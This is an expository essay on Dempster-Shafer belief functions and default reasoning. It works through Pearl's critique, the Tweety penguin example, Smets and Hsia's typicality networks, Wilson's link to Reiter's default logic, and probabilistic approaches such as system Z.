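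Encoding rules as material implications works in some cases. If the premise is certain, the conclusion gets exactly the weight of the rule. If a causal model is complete, with all its probabilities specified, translating each probability into a weighted implication and combining the implications reproduces the model. The encoding goes wrong when some of the probabilities are missing, which is the situation that first drew people to belief functions.

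One unwanted inference comes from chaining rules. A sprinkler makes the ground wet, and wet ground suggests rain. If both rules have weight 0.9, learning that the sprinkler was on produces a belief of 0.81 that it rained. Pearl wanted this inference blocked entirely, but the weights only weaken it.

Another problem is contraposition, the step from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". Suppose the rules "intelligent people are popular" and "fat people are unpopular" each have weight 0.9, and Joe is fat. The second rule reasonably implies that Joe is unpopular to degree 0.9. The contrapositive of the first rule, "unpopular people are unintelligent", then implies that he is unintelligent to degree 0.81. But people who accept the two rules don't mean to claim anything about the intelligence of fat people.

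Reasoning by cases produces the opposite error, too little belief. Suppose that "if A then B" has weight 0.9 and "if not A then B" has weight 0.7. Either A or not-A must be true, so by common sense the belief in B should be at least 0.7. But a proof of B that does not depend on A needs both rules, and the probability of drawing both is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Pearl illustrated this with invented weights for how far members of different religions keep the ban on pork: 0.9 for Muslims and 0.7 for Jews. If Joe is one or the other, the belief that Joe avoids pork is again 0.63. Now replace the single rule for Jews with four: 0.999 for Orthodox, 0.8 for Conservative, 0.4 for Reform and 0.2 for unaffiliated Jews. The belief falls to

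0.9 × 0.999 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0575,

although the lowest weight in the list is 0.2. More detailed information about Jewish practice has left almost no belief in anything. For readers who wanted something more practical, Pearl pointed to a patient who has either hepatitis or cirrhosis. The belief that the patient will develop some complication is the product of its weights for the two diseases, and so lower than for either of them.

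Could a cleverer belief function do better? Suppose we read the 0.7 and 0.9 as conditional probabilities and know nothing about Joe's religion beyond the two options. Pearl stated that no belief function can match the resulting bounds, and the numbers confirm it. Each of the four combinations of religion and conduct might have probability 0, so each single combination must have belief 0. The lowest possible probabilities for four pairs of combinations are:

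- Joe avoids pork: 0.7
- Joe eats pork: 0.1
- Joe is a Jew who avoids it or a Muslim who eats it: 0.1
- Joe is a Jew who eats it or a Muslim who avoids it: 0.3

If the single combinations had no mass, each pair's mass would have to equal its belief. These masses would add up to 1.2, but the masses in a mass function must add up to 1.

### Are the two rules distinct evidence?

Smets and Hsia agreed that 0.31 is the wrong answer for Tweety, but they blamed the user. Like Deutsch-McLeish, they argued that "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" are not distinct evidence, since every bird is either a penguin or some other bird.

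In the witness example, Betty's reliability is 0.9 before she speaks and does not depend on Sally's. The bird rule's 0.9, however, describes birds in general, most of which are not penguins. Learning that Tweety is a penguin is strong evidence that the rule fails for Tweety, so its weight should be near 0. If we discount it to 0 before combining the evidence, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0 that Tweety flies and 0.95 that Tweety does not, as expected.

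So the reply is correct about Tweety, but it is of limited use because the dependence can't be detected from the two mass functions. Someone who already knows how birds and penguins are related has to notice it and decide what to do. Smets published a definition of distinct evidence in 1992, two years after the argument with Pearl began.

The reply also does not cover the other examples. The rule about Muslims and the rule about Jews can rest on entirely separate evidence. Neither that example nor the one about Joe's intelligence produces any conflict, so the division in Dempster's rule does not affect them either.

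### The disjunctive rule

If the bird rule and the penguin rule should not go into Dempster's rule, how are they related? Smets and Hsia answered with a formula from Smets's 1978 thesis. It applies when we know that one of two things is the case but not which. The disjunctive rule multiplies masses as before but takes the union of the sets instead of their intersection:

m∪(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∪ C = A

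A union lies inside "flies" only if both sets do. For a bird that may be a penguin or some other bird, this gives

bel(flies | bird) = bel(flies | penguin) × bel(flies | other bird).

The formula fails on the example it was meant to explain. The belief that a penguin flies is 0, so the belief that a bird flies is also 0, however well other birds fly. The formula therefore cannot produce the default "birds fly" with weight 0.9. Using the whole mass functions gives a worse result. If penguins have 0.95 on "does not fly" and other birds have 0.95 on "flies", with 0.05 uncommitted in each case, every union is the whole frame, and the rule gives complete ignorance about whether birds fly. The rule does not account for how few birds are penguins, which the default depends on. Smets and Hsia wrote that even where the formula does not apply, the two beliefs are "somehow related", but they did not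 say how.

The disjunctive rule also yields the product that Pearl had presented as absurd. With weights of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two cases, the product is 0.63.

Smets defended such products in a 1992 reply, *Resolving misunderstandings about belief functions*. Pearl examined its arguments in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. In one of Smets's examples, somebody will choose a killer from three candidates, and we don't know how. Each candidate independently picks a weapon at random, a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Smets justified this by supposing that the person choosing prefers knives and first finds out which weapon each candidate has picked, so a gun is certain only if all three have picked guns.

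Pearl replied with a variation in which we know that the killer is chosen before the weapon. The choice of killer need not be random, but nobody can foresee the weapons, so the probability of a gun is 0.2 whoever is chosen. Pearl asked whether belief functions can express this knowledge of the order of events. The challenge is fair, because 0.008 is reasonable only if whoever selects the killer might know the weapons in advance.

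Smets could still say that 0.008 is not a betting rate. The pignistic probability of a gun is exactly 0.2 on a betting frame that records the killer as well as the weapon, but it is 0.248 on the plain frame {gun, knife}, which is higher than the probability for any of the three killers.

A bettor who keeps to one frame can still lose money. In the example of Joe and the pork, with the frame {avoids, eats}, the pignistic probability that Joe avoids pork is 0.85 if we learn that he is Jewish, 0.95 if we learn that he is Muslim, and 0.63 + 0.37/2 = 0.815 if we know only that he is one or the other. Somebody who sells a ticket on "avoids" at 0.815 and buys it back after learning Joe's religion is certain to lose at least 0.035. Smets argued in a 1993 paper that nobody can arrange such a sure loss against the TBM. In this example, the loss disappears if the betting frame also records Joe's religion,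 because the first price becomes 0.872, which is between the other two.

A finer frame does not always help, as Pearl's example of the three prisoners shows. One of three prisoners will be executed, with belief 1/3 for each. The first prisoner persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will be released. If the first prisoner is the one to die, the guard could name either, and we don't know how he would choose. The frame already includes the guard's answer. If the guard names the second prisoner, the mass of 1/3 on the second prisoner's death goes to the empty set, and division by 2/3 raises the first prisoner's belief in his own death to 1/2. The same happens if the guard names the third, so the first prisoner's belief and pignistic probability are certain to rise before the guard answers.

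According to Pearl, Smets accepted the rise to 1/2 as perfectly reasonable. But Smets conceded that the conclusion about Joe's intelligence is unsatisfactory. He wrote that the analysis left out constraints that we want to impose, and that adding them will correct it. The missing constraint here is that weight and intelligence are independent, and Pearl doubted that the TBM could express it. For the penguin example, Smets proposed adding a variable for whether a bird is typical, as in his work with Hsia. Both men agreed that using Dempster's rule blindly can be "very dangerous indeed", words that Pearl quoted with satisfaction.

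### Shafer's reply

Shafer's 1990 position paper appeared alongside Pearl's, so he replied to Pearl in the discussion that followed. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, written for a 1992 issue, he rejected the distinction between knowledge and evidence. He objected that most of what he knew, such as that his shirt was white and that he was in Maine, had nothing to do with general tendencies. Bayesians themselves choose, he argued, which information to use for prior probabilities and which to condition on.

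Pearl answered that ordinary language distinguishes general rules from observations. "If Fido is a dog, Fido barks" conveys something general about dogs, whereas a person reporting an observation would say that Fido is not a dog that fails to bark. Counterfactuals also show the difference. If all the blocks on a table happen to be green, it does not follow that a blue block would have been green had it been on the table, but if a shop paints all its boxes green, a blue box would have been green had the shop painted it. Pearl's argument seems to me the stronger one for defaults. Shafer may be right that the distinction is partly a matter of choice, but the Tweety example requires it, because "penguins are birds" matters there only as a statement about the two classes.

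Shafer was also unpersuaded by the principle behind the pork and prisoner examples, that a belief should lie between its values on two opposite assumptions. He found it persuasive only within a probability model that specifies in advance that we are about to learn which assumption is true. Outside such a model, he saw nothing odd about a belief that would rise whichever assumption proved true. Another discussant, Nic Wilson, pointed out that sets of probability distributions also violate the principle. Pearl granted this but noted that they satisfy a weaker version, in which the lower bound never falls below the smaller of the two conditional lower bounds. For Joe, the lower bound would have to be at least 0.7, so 0.63 violates even the weaker version.

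Shafer's remarks on reference classes bear more directly on the penguin example. A reference class is the group whose frequencies we apply to an individual. According to Shafer, belief functions are useful when different reference classes bear on different aspects of a problem. When several competing classes bear on the same question, we may have to weigh the arguments against each other instead of combining them. Birds and penguins are competing classes for the question of whether Tweety flies, so on Shafer's account there is little reason to combine the evidence from both by Dempster's rule.

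Pearl had already quoted a similar statement from Shafer in 1990. He concluded that belief functions suit problems in which the general relationships are strict, as in a circuit diagram or a taxonomy without exceptions, and only the particular evidence is uncertain. This excludes default reasoning. In his reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, Greg Provan accepted Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questioned the assumption that a degree of belief should mean the same thing whatever process produced it.

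### A finer frame

Deutsch-McLeish thought the combination could be saved by changing the frame. She acknowledges that Shafer (1990) had mentioned the same possibility in *Perspectives on the Theory and Practice of Belief Functions*. She objects to the usual encoding because its two defaults concern different populations, birds and penguins. Her frame therefore has four members: flying penguin, non-flying penguin, other flying bird and other non-flying bird.

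The bird rule puts 0.9 on the two kinds of flying bird together. The penguin rule is evidence against "flying penguin". By a common convention, evidence against a possibility goes on everything else in the frame, so the rule puts 0.95 on the other three members together.

| | Not a flying penguin: 0.95 | Whole frame: 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flying bird of either kind: 0.9** | other flying bird: 0.855 | flying bird of either kind: 0.045 |
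| **Whole frame: 0.1** | not a flying penguin: 0.095 | whole frame: 0.005 |

The single belief function satisfies both rules without conflict. The belief that a bird flies is 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, as the bird rule requires, and "flying penguin" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.05, as the penguin rule requires.

Suppose we learn that the bird is a penguin. Conditioning moves the 0.855 on "other flying bird" to the empty set, the 0.045 to "flying penguin", the 0.095 to "non-flying penguin", and the 0.005 to the set containing both kinds of penguin. Dividing the last three masses by their sum, 0.145, gives 0.31, 0.66 and 0.03. The result is the same as before because the new frame consists of the four combinations that the naive encoding leaves open for any bird, with the same masses on them.

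Deutsch-McLeish recognised that conditioning after the combination gives the same result as conditioning before it, and she rejected both. Besides objecting to applying bird statistics to penguins, she argued that the fact that we are considering penguins is not itself evidence about what flies. Instead of conditioning, she would look up the sets that concern penguins and read off the interval from 0 to 0.05.

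It is hard to say what that interval describes. If the frame is about one particular bird, then 0.05 is the plausibility that a bird of unknown species is a flying penguin, and conditioning is the way to take its species into account once that is learned. She also suggests reading the members as statements such as "penguins fly" and "other birds fly". These are not mutually exclusive, since penguins can stay on the ground while sparrows fly, so they cannot form a frame. Either way, the upper limit of the interval is ε₁ whatever weight the bird rule has, and reading it off gives the same answer as Ginsberg's metarule.

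She extended the method to two conflicting rules whose premises have no known relation. Take "pets are tame" and "birds are not tame", each with weight 0.9, and Sandy the pet ostrich. The frame again has four members, which pair each premise with "tame" or "not tame". The positive rule puts 0.9 on the single pair (pet, tame). The negative rule puts 0.9 on everything except (bird, tame). After combination, the belief in (pet, tame) is 0.9, but the belief in "not (bird, tame)" is 0.99, because the mass on (pet, tame) also implies it. The second step drops the premises and combines 0.9 for "tame" with 0.99 for "not tame". In general,

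bel(tame) = ε₂(1 − ε₁) / (1 + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂)

where ε₁ now belongs to the positive rule and ε₂ to the negative one. For Sandy this gives 0.083 for "tame" and 0.908 for "not tame".

The two rules are equally strong, but one wins easily because the method counts the mass that supports "tame" for pets a second time, as support for "not tame". Which rule benefits depends only on the wording. If we say "wild" instead of "not tame", the rules become "pets are not wild" and "birds are wild", and the method gives 0.083 for "wild" and 0.908 for "not wild". The conclusion is now that Sandy is tame, although the evidence has not changed. Applying Dempster's rule directly gives 0.474 to each side under either wording.

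Deutsch-McLeish counted the low figure for the positive conclusion in the method's favour because it agreed with a formula from probability theory, which divides ε₂(1 − ε₁) by the prior probability of the conclusion. With a prior of one half, the formula gives a probability of 0.18 that Sandy is tame. But it also gives 0.18 that Sandy is not tame, and the two probabilities should add up to 1. If we assume only that the two items of evidence are independent given that Sandy is tame, and given that Sandy is not, the likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9 cancel and the probability stays at one half.

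## Smets and Hsia's network for the penguin

Smets and Hsia wanted a belief of 0.95 that Tweety the penguin does not fly and a belief of 0 that it does. So they added a variable for whether a bird is typical and let the fact that Tweety is a penguin affect it. Their 1990 paper uses two networks for this because there are two kinds of default.

### Defaults that run backwards

In the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, the bird rule lets us conclude that an animal flies if we can prove that it is a bird and "it flies" is consistent with what we believe. *Alternative Approaches to Default Logic* (Delgrande, Schaub and Jackson, 1993) points out that such a rule works in one direction only. If we know that an animal does not fly, we cannot conclude that it is not a bird, because the rule does nothing until we have proved its prerequisite, "it is a bird". We also cannot conclude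 that an animal flies if we know only that it is a bird or a bat, even if bats have a flying rule of their own, because we can prove neither "bird" nor "bat".

The other kind of default has no prerequisite. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, treats "if it is a bird, it flies" as a hypothesis that we may assume whenever it is consistent with the facts. Once we assume it, it behaves like any other if-then sentence. We can infer "not a bird" from "does not fly" by contraposition, and if we add the rule that bats fly, we can infer that an animal flies when we know only that it is a bird or a bat.

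People still disagree about whether defaults should contrapose. Delgrande and colleagues give the example that people are normally not diabetic, but nobody would conclude from this that a diabetic is not a person. Wilson (2013), in *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*, a paper from 1990, observes that males typically don't have long beards, but that a long beard is no reason to think its owner is female. By contrast, Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, find "Sophie cannot read French, so she is not French" as compelling as "Sophie is French, so she can read French". They also see nothing obviously wrong with saying that non-flying things are typically not birds. That is true, but mainly because most things are not birds, and it would still be true if only half of all birds flew.

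Contraposition also creates a formal problem, and Crupi and colleagues trace the argument for this to Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Contraposing "birds fly" gives "things that don't fly are not birds." Weakening the conclusion gives "things that don't fly are either not birds or not penguins." Contraposing again gives "things that are both birds and penguins fly." These steps would extend any default to every subclass, so a logic of defaults has to block one of them. Crupi and colleagues keep contraposition and give up the weakening step.

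Smets and Hsia's first network is for defaults without a prerequisite, and their second is for Reiter's defaults. They left the choice between the two kinds of default to whoever builds the application.

### A variable for typical birds

The first network splits the bird rule in two. "If it is a bird and typical, it flies" has weight 1, and "it is typical" has weight 0.9. The typicality variable comes from John McCarthy, who used a similar one to handle exceptions in ordinary logic.

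Smets and Hsia then added three links for penguins, all with weight 1: penguins are birds, penguins are not typical birds, and typical penguins do not fly. "It is a typical penguin" has weight 0.95. To show that the pattern can be repeated, they added a super-penguin. Super-penguins are penguins but not typical ones, and typical super-penguins fly. The weight for "typical super-penguin" is 0.99 rather than 1, since a super-penguin may have a broken wing.

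A program called MacEvidence, which Hsia had written with Shenoy, combined all this by Dempster's rule. The main results are as follows.

| What we learn | Is it a bird? | Is it a penguin? | Does it fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | undecided | no, 0.9 | undecided |
| It is a bird | yes, 1 | no, 0.9 | yes, 0.9 |
| It is a penguin | yes, 1 | yes, 1 | no, 0.95 |
| It is a super-penguin | yes, 1 | yes, 1 | yes, 0.99 |
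| It does not fly | no, 0.9 | no, 0.9 | no, 1 |
| It is a bird that does not fly | yes, 1 | undecided | no, 1 |

The third row gives the answer that the naive encoding missed. The fifth row shows contraposition. If something does not fly, we believe to degree 0.9 that it is not a bird, and so at least as strongly that it is not both a bird and a penguin. But learning that something is both does not make us believe that it flies. The network therefore allows contraposition of the bird rule but not of every consequence of the rule, so the argument from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor does not apply to it.

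The first row is harder to accept. Before we know anything about an object, the network gives a belief of 0.9 that it is not a penguin, because "typical" has weight 0.9 for everything, including things that may not be birds, and no penguin is typical. Smets and Hsia concede that this result might be a reason to reject the formulation. The belief does not depend on how rare penguins are. If we watch more sparrows and raise the weight of "typical" to 0.99, this belief also rises to 0.99.

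### Where the conflict goes

The typicality variable changes nothing by itself. A weight of 0.9 on "typical" and a strict rule that typical birds fly amount to a weight of 0.9 on "if it is a bird, it flies", which is the naive encoding. The difference comes from the link encoding that penguins are not typical birds, which lets the exception act on the typicality variable.

We can see the effect by treating each weight as the chance that its statement is in force, as Pearl did. For a penguin there are four cases.

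| Statements in force | Mass | Naive encoding | First network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird and typical penguin | 0.855 | conflict | conflict |
| Typical bird only | 0.045 | flies | conflict |
| Typical penguin only | 0.095 | does not fly | does not fly |
| Neither | 0.005 | undecided | undecided |

In the naive encoding, the second case keeps its mass and produces the unwanted 0.31 for "flies". In the network, "typical bird" contradicts "penguin" whether or not the penguin is typical, so the second case's mass also goes to the empty set. This raises the conflict from 0.855 to 0.9. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.1 gives 0.95 for "does not fly" and leaves 0.05 undecided.

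Without the division, "does not fly" has a belief of 0.095. For the super-penguin, the conflict is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995, and the belief that it flies is 0.00495 before the division. The beliefs in the correct answers in the table are very small under the unnormalised rule, although the pignistic probabilities are the same under both rules.

No rearrangement of the links would help. Combination intersects sets, so mass on "flies" can only stay within "flies" or go to the empty set. Once we learn that Tweety is a bird and have 0.9 on "flies", new evidence can remove that belief only by turning it into conflict. At most 0.1 is then available for "does not fly", and only division can raise it to 0.95. The alternative is to remove earlier evidence, as Ginsberg did with his inverse.

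This is awkward for the transferable belief model, in which the division is optional. In his 1992 paper, Smets argued against dividing. He defined plausibility as the most support that a proposition could ever receive, and inferred that new information should never increase it. Before we learn anything, "Tweety is a penguin that does not fly" has a plausibility of 0.1 in the first network. After we learn that Tweety is a penguin and divide, the belief in it is 0.95, more than nine times its supposed maximum. Smets admitted that one could question his argument because it depends on a particular definition of plausibility, and the penguin example is a good reason to do so.

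The transferable belief model still allows Smets and Hsia to normalise. *About Updating* (2013) assigns the unnormalised rule to an "open world" and the normalised rule to a "closed world", in which the frame contains every possibility. The penguin network lists every combination of yes and no for its variables, so the closed-world version is reasonable here. But Smets also held that the larger the conflict, the more seriously one should reconsider the evidence. In this network, every ordinary penguin produces a conflict of 0.9, even though none of the evidence needs reconsidering.

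### Learning that something is a bird

The second network separates being a bird from learning that something is a bird. If I learn that Tweety is a bird, I give weight 1 to Tweety being a bird and weight 0.9 to Tweety being typical. As before, typical birds fly. Until I learn that an object is a bird, "typical" has no weight, so the network no longer assigns a belief of 0.9 that an unknown object is not a penguin.

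Consequences of actually being a bird attach to the "bird" variable. Smets and Hsia give the example of laying eggs, which an animal does because it is a bird, not because anybody has learned that it is one.

For penguins, Smets and Hsia add an auxiliary variable, XP, which becomes true when we learn that something is a penguin. Only a penguin for which XP is true counts as atypical. Learning "bird" then supports only the claim that "penguin" and XP are not both true, which leaves "penguin" undecided. Without XP, being a penguin would directly rule out being a typical bird, so the 0.9 support that "bird" gives to "typical" would also go to "not a penguin".

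Learning that an animal does not fly no longer supports any conclusion about whether it is a bird. Smets and Hsia note that the backward inference instead produces a belief of 0.9 that we have not *learned* that the animal is a bird. Similarly, once we have learned "bird", the links imply with weight 0.9 that we will not learn "penguin". These conclusions do little harm as long as nobody uses the network to predict what people will report.

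Smets and Hsia do not list the conflict in either network, but it follows from the weights.

| What we learn | Conclusion | Conflict in first network | Conflict in second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | flies, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Penguin | does not fly, 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bird and penguin | does not fly, 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Super-penguin | flies, 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Bird and super-penguin | flies, 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9 |

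If "penguin" is the first thing we learn, the second network gives 0.95 without normalisation, because no evidence yet supports "typical bird". In the usual example, however, we first learn that Tweety is a bird and later that it is a penguin. The conflict is then 0.9 again and the answer depends on normalisation, as it must for any network that has already given 0.9 to "flies".

The extra variables also restrict when the second network's penguin rule applies. Somebody has to set the variable "I learn that it is a penguin", whereas Reiter's rule applies whenever we can prove its prerequisite. Suppose we have learned that Tweety is a bird and then add a fact about where Tweety lives, with a link encoding that everything living there is a penguin. "Penguin" becomes certain, but XP and "typical penguin" get no support, so the network still gives a belief of 0.9 that Tweety flies. To avoid this,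 the user has to connect the fact to the learning variable as well.

### A bird that may be a penguin

Smets and Hsia suggest that the model is most useful when the information itself is uncertain, for example when the source may be unreliable. The distant bird that Ginsberg's metarule could not handle is a fair test. Suppose that it is a penguin with probability 0.6 and some other bird with probability 0.4. A weighted average of the two rules would give 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "flies" and 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for "does not fly".

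In the first network, combining the 0.6 for "penguin" with the 0.9 for "typical bird" produces a conflict of 0.54. The other masses are 0.36 on "flies", 0.057 on "does not fly" and 0.043 undecided. Dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.12 and 0.09. We are therefore fairly confident that the bird flies, although it is more likely than not to be a penguin. The second network gives the same figures if we have learned for certain that the animal is a bird.

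This happens because the belief that the bird is a penguin drops from 0.6 to 0.06/0.46 = 0.13. The weight on "typical bird" acts as evidence that the bird is not a penguin, strong enough to outweigh the sighting. When "penguin" is certain, all the conflict counts against "typical", as it should. When "penguin" is uncertain, the division also removes most of the cases in which the bird was a penguin. The networks therefore handle an exception correctly if it is certain, but if it is uncertain they do about as badly as Dempster's rule did without them.

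### Writing in the exceptions

Each new exception in the second network needs its own variables and links. The penguin requires four variables (being a penguin, learning that it is a penguin, typical penguin and XP) and six links. Smets and Hsia call the network cumbersome but stress that it is modular, since they could add the super-penguin without changing anything already there.

Mistakes in these additions can be hard to notice. If we forget the link that marks penguins as atypical birds, the first network goes back to 0.31 without any warning. In the second network, super-penguins need a link that sets XP. Without it, somebody who learns "bird" and "super-penguin" gets 0.999 for "flies" instead of 0.99, because the general bird rule is still active and adds to the more specific one.

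Each typicality variable also has to be specific to one property. If we added "typical birds build nests" and used the same variable as for flying, we would lose the support for concluding that any penguin builds a nest, merely because it does not fly. Smets and Hsia avoid this by defining a typical penguin as typical with respect to flying, but each further default about birds then needs its own typicality variable.

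In return, the user controls what happens in an exception. A hard exception implies that penguins do not fly, while a weak one only stops the bird rule from applying. To get the weak exception, the user removes the link from typical penguins to not flying. Learning that an animal is a penguin then leaves undecided whether it flies.

The construction also handles redundant information. In a standard example, Clyde is a circus elephant, circus elephants are royal elephants, royal elephants are elephants, elephants are grey, and royal elephants are not. Some earlier programs chose the answer with the shortest chain of links. They made Clyde "not grey", because the chain from "circus elephant" to "not grey" has two links and the chain to "grey" has three. Adding the redundant statement that circus elephants are elephants creates a two-link chain to "grey", so the two answers tie. Smets and Hsia's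 network gives "not grey" with or without that statement, because being a royal elephant blocks the rule that elephants are grey, whichever chain leads to "elephant".

Poole had already criticised abnormality conditions, McCarthy's version of the typicality variable, because someone still has to alter the general rule to allow for its exceptions. His own method compares the facts that each explanation needs. "Edna is an emu" is enough to apply both the emu rule and the bird rule, whereas "Edna is a bird" is enough only for the bird rule, so the emu rule is more specific and takes precedence. Smets later co-wrote a 1995 paper, *Belief functions and default reasoning* (Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets, 2013), on a belief-function method that also derives precedence from the rules. The paper describes the origin of the weights in the earlier work as an open question.

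### Weights close to 1

Smets and Hsia claimed that their answers turn into those of ordinary two-valued logic as the weights approach 1. Let x be the weight of "typical bird" and y the weight of "typical penguin". In the first network, learning "bird" gives "flies" a belief of x, and learning "penguin" gives "does not fly" a belief of y, for any x and y below 1. Both beliefs therefore approach 1. (The paper prints "flies" in the second case too, but this must be a misprint, because its own table has "does not fly".)

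This improves on the naive encoding, in which the result depended on the ratio of the two small doubts. Here the result is the same whichever weight approaches 1 faster.

Setting the weights to 1 gives a different result from letting them approach 1. If x is exactly 1, "penguin" completely contradicts "typical bird", the conflict is 1, and Dempster's rule is undefined. *About Updating* states the general condition that normalised conditioning works only if the new information has a plausibility above 0. Here the plausibility of "penguin" is 1 − x. Under the unnormalised rule, the belief that the penguin does not fly is y(1 − x), which goes to 0 as x approaches 1.

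The second network has the same difficulty when we learn that an animal is a bird and see that it does not fly. The paper's text gives "flies" belief x here, which would approach 1, but its table gives "does not fly" weight 1. The table is right, because an observation that is certain overrides a default for every x below 1.

### Reiter's logic as a limit

Wilson found a more general connection between defaults and weights close to 1. He interprets a default of weight 0.9 as a strict rule with an extra, unstated condition that holds with probability 0.9, which is equivalent to the typicality variable. For defaults that should not be used in reverse, he replaces the if-then sentence with a one-way rule of inference. This rule lets us derive "flies" from "bird" without letting us derive anything about birds from "does not fly". It applies however we arrived at "bird", so it avoids the gap in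 the second network.

For Wilson, as for Pearl, belief is the probability of provability, but Wilson's random selections contain one-way rules. For a library on a public holiday, one default supports "open" and another supports "closed". As both weights approach 1, belief in one answer also approaches 1 if the doubt about its default shrinks much faster than the doubt about the other. Reiter's logic also gives two answers here, called extensions, which are sets of beliefs that result from applying the defaults as far as consistency allows. The logic does not determine which one to accept.

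Wilson proved that this match is general for normal defaults, which check only whether their own conclusion is consistent. Reiter's extensions are exactly the sets of statements whose beliefs approach 1 for some choice of rates. To see why, we can take a largest possible set of rules that do not contradict each other and let the doubts about those rules shrink much faster than the doubts about the rest. Any other consistent selection must leave out at least one rule from the set, so its probability includes one of the very small doubts and becomes negligible. The proof needs the division, because with two opposed rules the conflict approaches 1 and the unnormalised beliefs in both "open" and "closed" approach 0.

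When a default checks the consistency of something other than its conclusion, Wilson's encoding matches Witold Łukaszewicz's modified version of Reiter's logic. Łukaszewicz's version differs from Reiter's original on a rule such as "if A is consistent, conclude not-A". Under Reiter's definition, this rule has no extension, because applying it removes the reason for applying it, and not applying it leaves that reason in place. In Wilson's encoding, selecting the rule always produces a contradiction, so those selections are excluded and only the original facts remain.

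A later paper, Wilson (1993), *Default logic and Dempster-Shafer theory*, develops another version of Reiter's logic as a limiting case. This version is simpler to compute. Unlike Reiter's original logic, it is also cumulative, meaning that adding one of our conclusions to the facts does not change the others.

One-way rules don't give the penguin rule priority over the bird rule. With one-way rules for both, the penguin has two extensions, one in which it flies and one in which it doesn't. Wilson therefore sets the priority by hand, as Smets and Hsia do, but he sets it in the probabilities of the unstated conditions. The penguin rule applies with probability 0.95. The bird rule applies only when the penguin rule doesn't, and then with probability 0.9. This gives 0.95 for "does not fly", 0.045 for "flies" and 0.005 undecided. There is no conflict to divide out, because Wilson specifies new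 joint probabilities for the two rules instead of combining them as independent evidence.

Smets and Hsia leave all of the remaining 0.05 undecided. Their answer seems better for Tweety, because a rule about birds learned mostly from sparrows and pigeons is a poor guide to what an unusual penguin will do.

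## The Nixon example and defaults with infinitesimal exceptions

Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are generally pacifists and Republicans generally are not, so the two defaults give opposite answers about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Neither group is a subclass of the other, and most researchers want a system of default reasoning to draw no conclusion here. Bourne (1999) argues in *Default reasoning using maximum entropy and variable strength defaults* that any answer would favour one rule over the other, and that merely recoding the problem could then reverse the answer.

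If each rule has a weight of 0.9, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.474 that Nixon is a pacifist and 0.474 that he is not, with a conflict of 0.81. These are the same numbers as for the two friends who disagreed about the tree limb, and they represent a tie well enough. If we raise the weight of the Republican rule to 0.95, the beliefs become 0.31 and 0.66, the same as for Tweety the penguin. These beliefs are reasonable for Nixon, because the weaker rule should still have some influence, but wrong for Tweety, because the bird rule should have none. Dempster's rule does not distinguish a near-tie from an exception, since it uses the same two weights in both calculations.

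Bourne distinguishes two ways one default can override another: by being stronger or by being more specific. A single number attached to each rule can express its strength but not its specificity. If people hold religious beliefs more firmly than political ones, the Quaker rule might override the Republican rule because it is stronger. If we also knew that Quakers were usually Republicans, the Quaker rule would override the Republican rule because it was more specific, however strong the Republican rule was.

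In their 1995 paper, Benferhat and colleagues replace ordinary strengths with masses that are all 0, infinitely close to 0, or infinitely close to 1. The rules determine which of the tiny doubts must be smaller than which others, so nobody has to supply numbers or state that penguins are atypical birds, as Smets and Hsia did. They wanted a system that gives penguin rules precedence over bird rules, lets penguins inherit the other properties of birds, stays undecided about Nixon, and ignores repeated rules. By their account, no existing system did all of this.

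### Probabilities close to 1

Adams proposed the underlying idea in 1975, and Pearl later adopted it. "Birds fly" means that the probability that a bird flies is above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as we like. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if its probability approaches 1 as ε approaches 0 in every probability distribution that satisfies the defaults.

Suppose that birds fly, penguins don't fly and penguins are birds, and that each rule has at most a fraction ε of exceptions. Then at most ε of penguins fly, and at least 1 − ε of them are birds. So among the penguins that are birds, at most ε/(1 − ε) fly. This bound is about 0.053 for ε = 0.05, and it approaches 0 as ε does. The calculation doesn't use the rule that birds fly, so the penguin rule takes precedence automatically.

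In 1990, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor described the same kind of reasoning with a short list of rules known as system P. Under one of them, cautious monotonicity, if A's are generally B's and generally C's, then things that are both A and B are generally C's. This rule applies to the penguin example. Another rule allows reasoning by cases. Pearl's example of Joe and the pork violated it because the weights of the two cases multiplied, but the product of two weights that approach 1 also approaches 1, so the violation disappears in the limit. According to *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (Giordano and Gliozzi, 2019), researchers widely accept these rules as a conservative core of default reasoning.

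System P is too cautious to use alone. It does not let us infer "red birds fly" from "birds fly", even when we have no reason to think that colour matters. Adams's definition allows a population of a million birds in which the only red ones are a hundred that cannot fly, while all the others fly. The default then holds for 99.99 per cent of the birds but for none of the red ones.

Pearl's system Z, published in 1990, goes further by sorting the rules into layers. Pearl calls a rule "tolerated" if its premise and conclusion can both be true without breaking any other rule. "Birds fly" is tolerated because a flying bird that isn't a penguin breaks no rule, so it goes into the first layer. "Penguins don't fly" is not yet tolerated, because a flightless penguin breaks the bird rule if it is a bird, and the rule that penguins are birds if it isn't. Once the bird rule is removed, repeating the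 test puts the two penguin rules in the second layer.

The highest layer in which a situation breaks a rule sets its rank, and system Z selects the situations with the lowest rank. A penguin that flies breaks a second-layer rule, while one that doesn't fly breaks only a first-layer rule, so penguins don't fly. A red bird that flies breaks no rules, so red birds fly.

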